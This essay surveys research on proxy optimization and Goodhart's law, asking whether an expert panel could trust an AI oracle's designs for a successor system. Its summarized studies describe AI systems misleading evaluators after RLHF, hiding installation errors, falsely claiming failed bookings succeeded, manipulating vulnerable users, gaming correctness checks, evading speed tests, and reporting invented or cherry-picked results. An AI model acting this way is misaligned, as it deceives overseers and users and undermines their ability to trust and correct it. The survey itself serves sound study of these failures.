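Armstrong argued that effort put into making a world look good is taken away from making it good. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade-off mathematically. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world but give a machine a proxy that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the machine can't keep raising one attribute without eventually lowering another.

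One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the squares of these four attributes cannot exceed 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16, and the proxy measures only revenue and engagement. Improving these two raises the total value at first, to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. If the machine continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to 0, assuming they can go no lower. The total is then about 14, less than at the start.

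Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy will be at its minimum. The proof requires the proxy to be continuous and to increase with each attribute it includes. It also requires the resource constraint to be continuous and to tighten as any attribute increases. Driving the omitted attributes to their minimums may be harmless if those minimums are acceptable.

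A second theorem says when optimization eventually pushes people's utility below any level one chooses. Besides the same assumptions about the proxy and the constraint, it assumes that:

- people's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute
- the machine pushes the proxy as high as it can go
- at least one attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough
- for any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a compact set.

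Compactness here means roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. It holds, for example, if attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as the attribute increases.

Neither theorem involves random error or a machine with bad intentions. For an oracle's designs, the missing attribute could be the protection an expensive training stage gives against failures at full power. Omitting that stage frees resources for something the panel can see, such as higher test scores.

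The theorems are less informative about how soon the damage begins, because they describe a proxy that the machine has pushed to its limit. When a panel chooses between ten specifications, improving the proxy may still help. The damage is also limited if the unseen attribute cannot fall far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimizing a proxy is beneficial if the machine keeps every attribute outside the proxy constant. Optimization also helps, at least for small changes, if the proxy covers whatever people currently care about most and the machine does not waste resources. People can then update the proxy as their priorities change, as long as the machine moves slowly enough. For the laboratory, this would mean working out what its panel has been missing before the oracle's designs change too much.

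### Goodhart's curse and the four variants of Goodhart's law

Yudkowsky coined the term Goodhart's curse for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Optimizing a proxy tends to seek out places where the proxy overstates true value, even if the optimizer is neutral and aims only for a high proxy score. According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for this. The theorems on heavy tails and unseen attributes supply some of them.

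Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal:

| Variant | How the link breaks | Does it need another agent with aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses favourable errors | No |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur where the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds | No |
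| Causal | Someone intervenes to raise the score in a way that does not raise value | No |
| Adversarial | Another agent responds to the proxy in pursuit of its own goal | Yes, but the goal can be a high score |

Garrabrant's case of independent normal errors involves only regressional Goodhart. This effect occurs with every imperfect proxy, but on its own it makes the chosen option less good than it looked, not harmful.

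Extremal effects can be much worse. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which the proxy is a random whole number from 0 to 1,000. The true value equals the proxy, except that it is 0 when the proxy is 1,000. The two are almost perfectly correlated, but choosing the highest proxy gives the worst possible value. Manheim and Garrabrant give the more practical example of instruments that read too low in winds beyond their design limit. A panel could face this problem if it judged powerful successors by rules it learned from weak ones.

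Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal variant with a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything. Something similar could happen if sound specifications have usually come with long lists of passed tests because careful designers test more. A panel that asks for longer lists may get them without getting more careful designs. This particular problem does not arise if the panel only chooses among the proposals of an oracle that never changes, because the panel is then selecting and not intervening. Training the oracle on the panel's verdicts, or returning proposals with objections, can introduce it.

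The adversarial variant includes two cases. In the first, an agent has a goal of its own and arranges for high scores to coincide with what it wants. An oracle would need a stake in what people build to do this, so the case does not apply to a disinterested oracle. The second case is the cobra effect. According to a story about colonial India, the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders wanted the reward and didn't need to care how many cobras there were. Similarly, an oracle that learns to seek approval aims only for a favorable verdict from the panel, so it needs no stake in what people build.

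### How strongly does best-of-n select?

Researchers often measure selection pressure by how far it moves the outputs from the base distribution. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

where Q(x) is the probability of output x before selection and P(x) is its probability afterwards. The unit is the nat. A KL divergence of zero means that selection has changed nothing.

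For best-of-n, the calculation is short. Give each design a rank r between 0 and 1, according to the share of the oracle's designs that score lower. The rank of a random design is spread evenly over this range, but the winner of n has probability density n·r^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

This is exact if ties never occur and an upper limit otherwise. The upper limit is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. When n is large, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 2.3 nats.

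Best-of-n also can make any kind of design at most n times as common among the winners as it is in the base distribution, because a design can only win if it is in the batch. If one specification in a million has a particular flaw, choosing the best of 1,000 will select a specification with that flaw at most once in a thousand tries, even if the flaw guarantees the top score. This limit gives little protection against common flaws. If 5% of specifications have hidden flaws, a batch of 20 contains at least one of them 64% of the time.

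Training on approval has no such limit, because each update starts from the model the previous update produced. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion candidates to reach 20 nats.

Still, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence (measured in nats) to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They found that training used far more of it than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement in score. A model can change in ways unrelated to the score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

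A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. Developers often penalize KL divergence to keep a trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some model has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Such a model occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score and otherwise behaves almost like the original. If true value is light-tailed, the average true value hardly changes. The theorem applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text, and it does not require error and value to be independent.

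They also proved a more encouraging result. If error and value are independent and light-tailed, value has no upper bound, and the scores vary continuously, then weakening the penalty towards zero raises the average true value without limit.

Best-of-n is safer than penalized training when scores have heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of such scores, the reward that best-of-n can reach grows only as a power of ln n. Best-of-n therefore avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart.

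### Experiments on reward-model overoptimization

Gao and colleagues also tested how true quality changes as optimization gets stronger. In RLHF, a reward model is a model of people's judgements. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" in place of people. They used its ratings to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each proxy, by either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

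The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

- for best-of-n, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model and its training data. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since KL divergence is d², the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence that gives the best result. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

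Larger proxy models and more training data gave better results. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and it exploited the proxy to a similar extent. This is some evidence that more capable oracles don't necessarily exploit a given panel more, but it is weak evidence about current systems because the two language models had only 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

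With only independent normal noise, the gold score would have kept rising, so something else must have contributed to its fall. Heavy-tailed errors are one possibility, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 answers from a language model looked roughly normal, and a search for high-scoring text found only small gains. They think it more likely that error and quality are related, so that answers with large errors in their favour tend to be worse. They did not test the reward models that Gao and colleagues used, so they could not rule out heavy tails there.

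*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted how often another model, GPT-4, preferred the resulting answers. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

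Stronger selection does not always make designs worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as selection gets stronger. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a bounded true reward, true reward changes direction at most once. This makes the best amount of selection easier to find, provided that someone can measure true reward.

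*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several reward models reduced the decline in earlier experiments but did not eliminate it. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models but leaves the ones they share. Adding more engineers with the same training to a panel would have the same limitation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the original experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most about

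σ√(2 × min[K, ln(pM)])

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further optimization brings no more benefit and risks making the result worse. The corresponding scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

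Supporting stronger selection therefore takes much more feedback. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), a laboratory needs to square the number of comparisons to double K. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the possible gain by only about 40%. The theory assumes that true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, so a panel whose errors are concentrated in flawed designs could do worse.

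In a legal reasoning experiment reported in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. Training made the answers look much more like good legal work without making them better or worse, and the proxy score alone could not reveal this.

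## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead their evaluators?

The overoptimization experiments used a model in place of people, so they could not show whether training on approval also fools people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with RLHF, paid people to judge answers from before and after the training, and checked those judgments against whether the answers were correct. Their models resemble a disinterested oracle, because the training rewarded them only for the score of each answer.

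### Judging answers and programs against the clock

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and argued for it. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a program for each problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all of that problem's unit tests (automatic checks). There were 34 tests per problem on average.

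The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The other was more general and imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest unit tests, which was meant to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

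After training, 35 experienced readers judged the reading answers, with three minutes and the full passage for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
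|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Their headline figures, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are percentage-point increases, and both are rises of about 60% relative to the starting rates.

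The models barely became more accurate. In the programming task, approval and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. In the reading task, evaluators would probably have caught a typical wrong answer before training but probably missed one afterwards. However, these evaluators were weak from the start, as they were wrong about 42% of the time on questions with two options, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

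The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's incorrect programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The training did not include those tests. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. In one case, evaluators accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the official tests, but easily found the error in the original model's version, which passed 58.3%.

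Carelessness does not explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. On the RLHF models, the probe did little better than guessing. Perhaps errors can become persuasive without the model having anything like a plan to deceive, but a better probe might have detected one.

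### The story that the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems with the reading task. One was that the reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story itself, so it could not check an answer and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

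The model in training saw only the first 480 or so tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to check whether these shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 86% to 88% as insufficient. A model that cannot find the answer can still raise its score by arguing better.

Using the original code, Chandna and colleagues again found that the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish quotations that matched the story from those that did not. After these changes, accuracy rose to about 70%, and the reward rose with it.

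When Chandna and colleagues removed the story text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original pattern. The older model or its instructions must have contributed, but the team did not test the two separately.

The re-examination is limited because it reran only the reading task with the general reward, used a different base model, and had no human evaluators. The lack of evaluators matters because the improved model still got about 30% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. The original finding about false positives could still hold for those answers.

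Even so, training could make accepted answers more reliable if accuracy rises enough to outweigh the more persuasive errors. Suppose evaluators accept 80% of correct answers both before and after training. If half the answers are correct at first and evaluators accept 47% of the wrong ones, 37% of accepted answers are wrong. If training raises accuracy to 70% but leads evaluators to accept 70% of the wrong answers, only 27% of accepted answers are wrong, even though the remaining errors are harder to catch.

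The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They did not repeat this experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The result is still modest evidence because it comes from only ten students, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

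In a reply published with the re-examination, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real reviewers, who have too little time to check every answer against a long text. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had neither instructed the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper never mentioned these choices, although a table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them.

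The reply is only partly convincing. A hurried reader can still look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do. Limited reviewing time also does not justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. Still, that restriction could resemble the laboratory's situation if the oracle cannot know whether a safeguard will work at full power. In that case, training on the panel's verdicts cannot teach it the answer, but may make it more convincing.

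### What approval rewards when reviewers see only part

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. In their model, something happens, s, with a true value G(s). The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), forms a belief B about what might have happened, and judges by the average value of the possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

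The sum covers every possible course of events s′. If evaluators compare enough examples and more often prefer those they believe are better, standard RLHF trains the model to maximize G_obs instead of G.

When G_obs is higher than G, the difference is the evaluator's overestimation. When it is lower, the difference is the evaluator's underestimation. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

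- **Deceptive inflation** increases the average overestimation and looks better to the evaluator.
- **Overjustification** reduces the average underestimation but makes the true result worse.

They prove that if no behaviour has both the highest apparent value and the highest true value, the best-looking behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

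One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the evaluator reads. Suppose the installation succeeds 80% of the time. Success is worth 1, a failure that appears in the log is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because the user discovers it later. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing, and so values the outcome at −0.6 on average.

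| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors in the log | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.60 |

Training on approval therefore rewards hiding errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation, even though hiding them halves the true value. The incentive disappears if the evaluator is suspicious enough, which in this example means believing that silence hides a failure more than two thirds of the time.

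Too much suspicion can lead to overjustification. In another of their examples, the software prints nothing when it installs successfully, and a suspicious evaluator assumes that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print a long, unwanted log. In the laboratory's case, the oracle might choose a safeguard that is easy to demonstrate to the panel over a better one that is hard to demonstrate.

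The theorem does not give the size of either effect. Lang and colleagues also note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would not misjudge its average performance. In the installation example, such an evaluator would know that the assistant always tries, so silence must mean failure. A panel could get closer to this knowledge by learning how the laboratory trained its oracle and what that training rewarded.

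Developers could also account for the evaluator's limited view during training. In four small tests, this method found the best behaviour three times, once by luck, while ordinary RLHF never did. The method requires developers to know what evaluators believe when they see only part of the evidence. Even then, the same feedback can fit several goals, and no algorithm can identify the right one without further assumptions.

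The dispute over the reading task is therefore largely about how much reviewers can see. In right-or-wrong tasks like this one, the average overestimation is the proportion of all answers that evaluators wrongly accept. A reward model without access to the story can score an invented quotation as highly as a real one. When it has the story and information about which quotations are genuine, answering correctly becomes a much better way to score well. But when Chandna and colleagues removed the story text again, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so training may not inflate scores even when reviewers' limited view makes that possible.

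In the programming task, evaluators could see every line of code but lacked the time to work out what it did. Lang and colleagues' theorem covers missing information but not a shortage of time. Code that evaluators have no time to understand can have much the same effect as hidden code, but more time would help only if they can see the code.

### Training on users' reactions

Similar problems can arise when developers train models directly on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim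 that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, and in the booking setting it stopped the false claims of success. But the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This supports Armstrong's concern that selection can favour behaviour that gets around an added check, though the check did remove the more obvious problem.

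In another setting, users asked for help with problems such as substance abuse. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. Random checks could easily miss such behaviour, since a sample of 50 users would include none of those affected 36% of the time.

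When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A panel that relies on an oracle's explanation could therefore read a reassuring account of a bad design.

Paid evaluators are usually harder to exploit because the model has no information about the individual who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. The laboratory's panel may lose some of this protection if the same engineers judge every round, because the model could then learn tricks that work on those engineers in particular. The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what training can do with exploitable ratings, but not how often real people give them.

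### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The case therefore does not isolate the effect of the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

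Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the company's other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on what users liked.

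This procedure missed the sycophancy, although a specific test might have exposed it. Some experts noticed that something was wrong, which is encouraging for expert review, and the problem became clear within days of the release. However, the laboratory may not be able to rely on a quick rollback if the successor fails at full power.

People's ratings can also be misleading before any model learns to exploit them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that evaluators sometimes have no settled opinion and construct an answer on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers were biased in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Selection can exploit this kind of bias more easily than random noise. However, the paper is mainly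 about value judgements, so it is less relevant to whether a program works than to how much risk a panel should accept for a cheaper design.

### Would expert reviewers do better?

An expert panel could spend weeks on a specification instead of ten minutes, and its engineers would have better tools than the students did. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill or time limits, so their results don't show how much this would help. A successor's specification would also be far more complex than a short program, and the extra time may not be enough for the panel to check most of the design's important behaviour.

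The students in the programming experiment relied on a few simple tests, so a panel could use a larger and less predictable set. It could also reject code that is needlessly hard to read, as long as sound designs don't need to be equally complicated. These measures would address the weaknesses that the trained model exploited, though further training might teach the model to exploit others.

It is also unclear how a more capable model would change the results. The models that Wen and colleagues trained had only about 7 billion parameters and barely improved at the tasks themselves. A stronger model may be more able to earn approval by being right, as the rerun with the full story suggests, but it may also be better at producing errors that experts miss.

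All the errors counted in these experiments were hidden from the evaluators, but a stronger procedure could identify them. The incorrect programs failed official tests, and readers without a time limit had established the correct answers about the stories. Researchers could study expert panels the same way, using designs with known flaws. That would not measure how often a panel approves flaws that no existing test can find, the kind the laboratory has most reason to worry about.

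## Do hidden flaws appear in machine-made designs, code and research?

Even programs far simpler than an oracle sometimes produce work with hidden flaws. In digital evolution, a program makes a population of random candidates, scores them, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. The program has no model of the people who wrote the scoring code and no goals for what people do with the result. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose programs surprised them.

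### Searches with no aims at all

In 1997, Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable, and the software controls how hard the brakes hold the cable. Feldt's simulator gave high scores to designs that stopped the plane with little force on the plane and its pilot. He expected a long search, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect designs appeared almost at once. He traced their scores to the simulator's arithmetic. Some designs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over and the simulator recorded zero force.

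Random changes produced the first of these designs, and selection then made them common, because no design could match a force of zero without exploiting the simulator's error. Feldt found the flaw only because the scores looked too good. If the simulator had understated some forces by only 5%, selection would still have favoured designs that benefited from the error, but he might never have looked for it.

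In another story, Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves and compete for space. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than their parents. After a while, copying speeds still rose. The test environment used different inputs from the main one, and some programs had evolved to copy themselves slowly whenever they received the test inputs.

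Ofria then made the inputs match, but the programs evolved to use their speed-boosting tricks only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test by luck and copied themselves quickly afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and deleting any program that was about to outcompete its ancestors.

Here the check caused the concealment, because without it a fast program would have gained nothing by slowing down during a test. Ofria could also measure what he cared about directly, in the environment where it mattered. To do the same, a laboratory with a design for a successor AI would have to run the successor at full power.

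The two stories show that selection can produce hidden flaws without any intent, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues collected the stories because they were surprising, and nobody counted the searches that produced ordinary, sound designs.

### Faster code and better constructions

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. An evolutionary search keeps the fastest kernels that give correct answers. Sakana reported that many kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Outside users then ran one of the most impressive kernels and found that it was slower than the original code. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness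 check.

Selection probably matters a great deal in a case like this. Suppose one in 1,000 candidate kernels passes the check without doing the work. A kernel chosen at random would have this flaw 0.1% of the time, but the fastest of 1,000 candidates would have it about 63% of the time, because skipping a calculation is faster than doing it.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, also combines language models with evolutionary search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and reported that it sometimes found loopholes in the verifier, the program that scores candidates, instead of real solutions. This could happen when a condition had to hold everywhere but the verifier made only a limited number of checks. For example, if a function must be positive over a whole interval and the verifier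 tests 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero only between those points will pass.

Mathematicians can often close such a gap with exact arithmetic, or with interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds. AlphaEvolve also produced many genuine results, some better than any previously known. The exploits were therefore manageable, but mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a solution, and the laboratory's panel has no such definition of a sound successor.

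### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that users reported in open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and here too the patch counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked whether the projects' maintainers would accept the same patches.

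METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects and gave them 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell them who had written each patch, but they knew that the patches had passed automated tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so part of the gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions comes from disagreement among maintainers. METR's averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, a little over half the rate for human patches. After METR adjusted for the acceptance rate of human patches, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

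Some rejected patches did not solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the program, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the functional faults resemble the flaws that a laboratory fears in a successor. METR also notes that human programmers usually revise a patch after receiving comments, while the models had one attempt.

The tests were still a useful filter. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Tests can reject valid patches more often elsewhere. OpenAI notes that the tests in coding benchmarks can be too strict because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every correct solution.

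METR's method suggests that selection by tests did not cause the faults that maintainers found, at least at this stage. Each model wrote its patch before the tests ran, and nobody chose the best of many attempts, so the faults were already there. Developers may have trained the models on similar tests, which could have favoured code that passes without being good, but METR did not compare models with and without such training.

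One comparison between models fits that suspicion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in the patches that passed. The pattern did not continue in later models. The main change with Claude Opus 4 was that fewer patches failed the tests and more had poor code quality as their only fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality. METR also found that scores rose more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but this result was weak, and it was not statistically significant when METR included only the best model at each time. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so current models may do better.

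### Papers written by AI systems

A research paper is more like a successor's specification than a patch is, because it makes claims that readers cannot check just by running a test. The AI Scientist, another Sakana AI system, proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the system a simple film recommendation program and two ideas for reducing the energy such programs use, and the system proposed ten more ideas.

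Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to test a new evaluation method with four settings, but the code used the same setting every time and never reran the standard method for comparison. The results still made the new method look better. Another paper claimed an improvement in energy efficiency because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had increased.

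Nobody had selected these papers for approval. The only filter was whether the code ran, and the system could revise the code up to five times. This filter removed five experiments with obvious faults and left those whose faults did not stop the code from running. The remaining faults are what one would expect from careless work that passes a weak check, and they would almost certainly have existed without the check. The study is also small, with only one dataset, and it used a language model from 2024.

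The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the most serious errors and cited other problems instead. When Beel and colleagues gave it ten human papers, it rejected nine, including at least four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything keeps out many flaws, but the few papers it accepts may still be unsound.

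Another paper from The AI Scientist did better, passing the first round of peer review for a workshop at a leading AI conference, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It was one of three papers the developers had submitted.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn that developers could submit many cheaply produced papers and report only those that reviewers accept. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a batch of 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Conference decisions are noisy enough to make this a concern. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results suggested that about half the accepted papers would have failed a second review. This kind of selection mostly exploits luck, so an accepted paper would be less impressive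 than it looks, as in the optimizer's curse.

### What readers miss without the working records

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found a way to expose flaws in AI-written research that a reader of the finished paper could miss. They tested a later version of The AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, by having each develop a method for classifying sequences of coloured shapes according to a secret rule. They invented the task so that neither system could have seen the answers in its training data.

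Luo and colleagues then made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong without telling the systems. A valid method should score no more than about 80% or 70% respectively, so a much higher score is a warning sign. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and in four of those it reported scores between 97% and 100%. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the change of data. The researchers think the system's internal scoring encouraged these shortcuts, but they did not test this by removing the scoring.

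They also tested whether a language model acting as an auditor could detect four kinds of flaw: poorly chosen benchmarks, training on test data, misleading measures of success, and reporting only the best test results. For each kind of flaw, the auditor judged 200 research projects, half of which had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the auditor received | Correct verdicts | Flawed projects it caught | Sound projects it wrongly flagged |
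|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, working records and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

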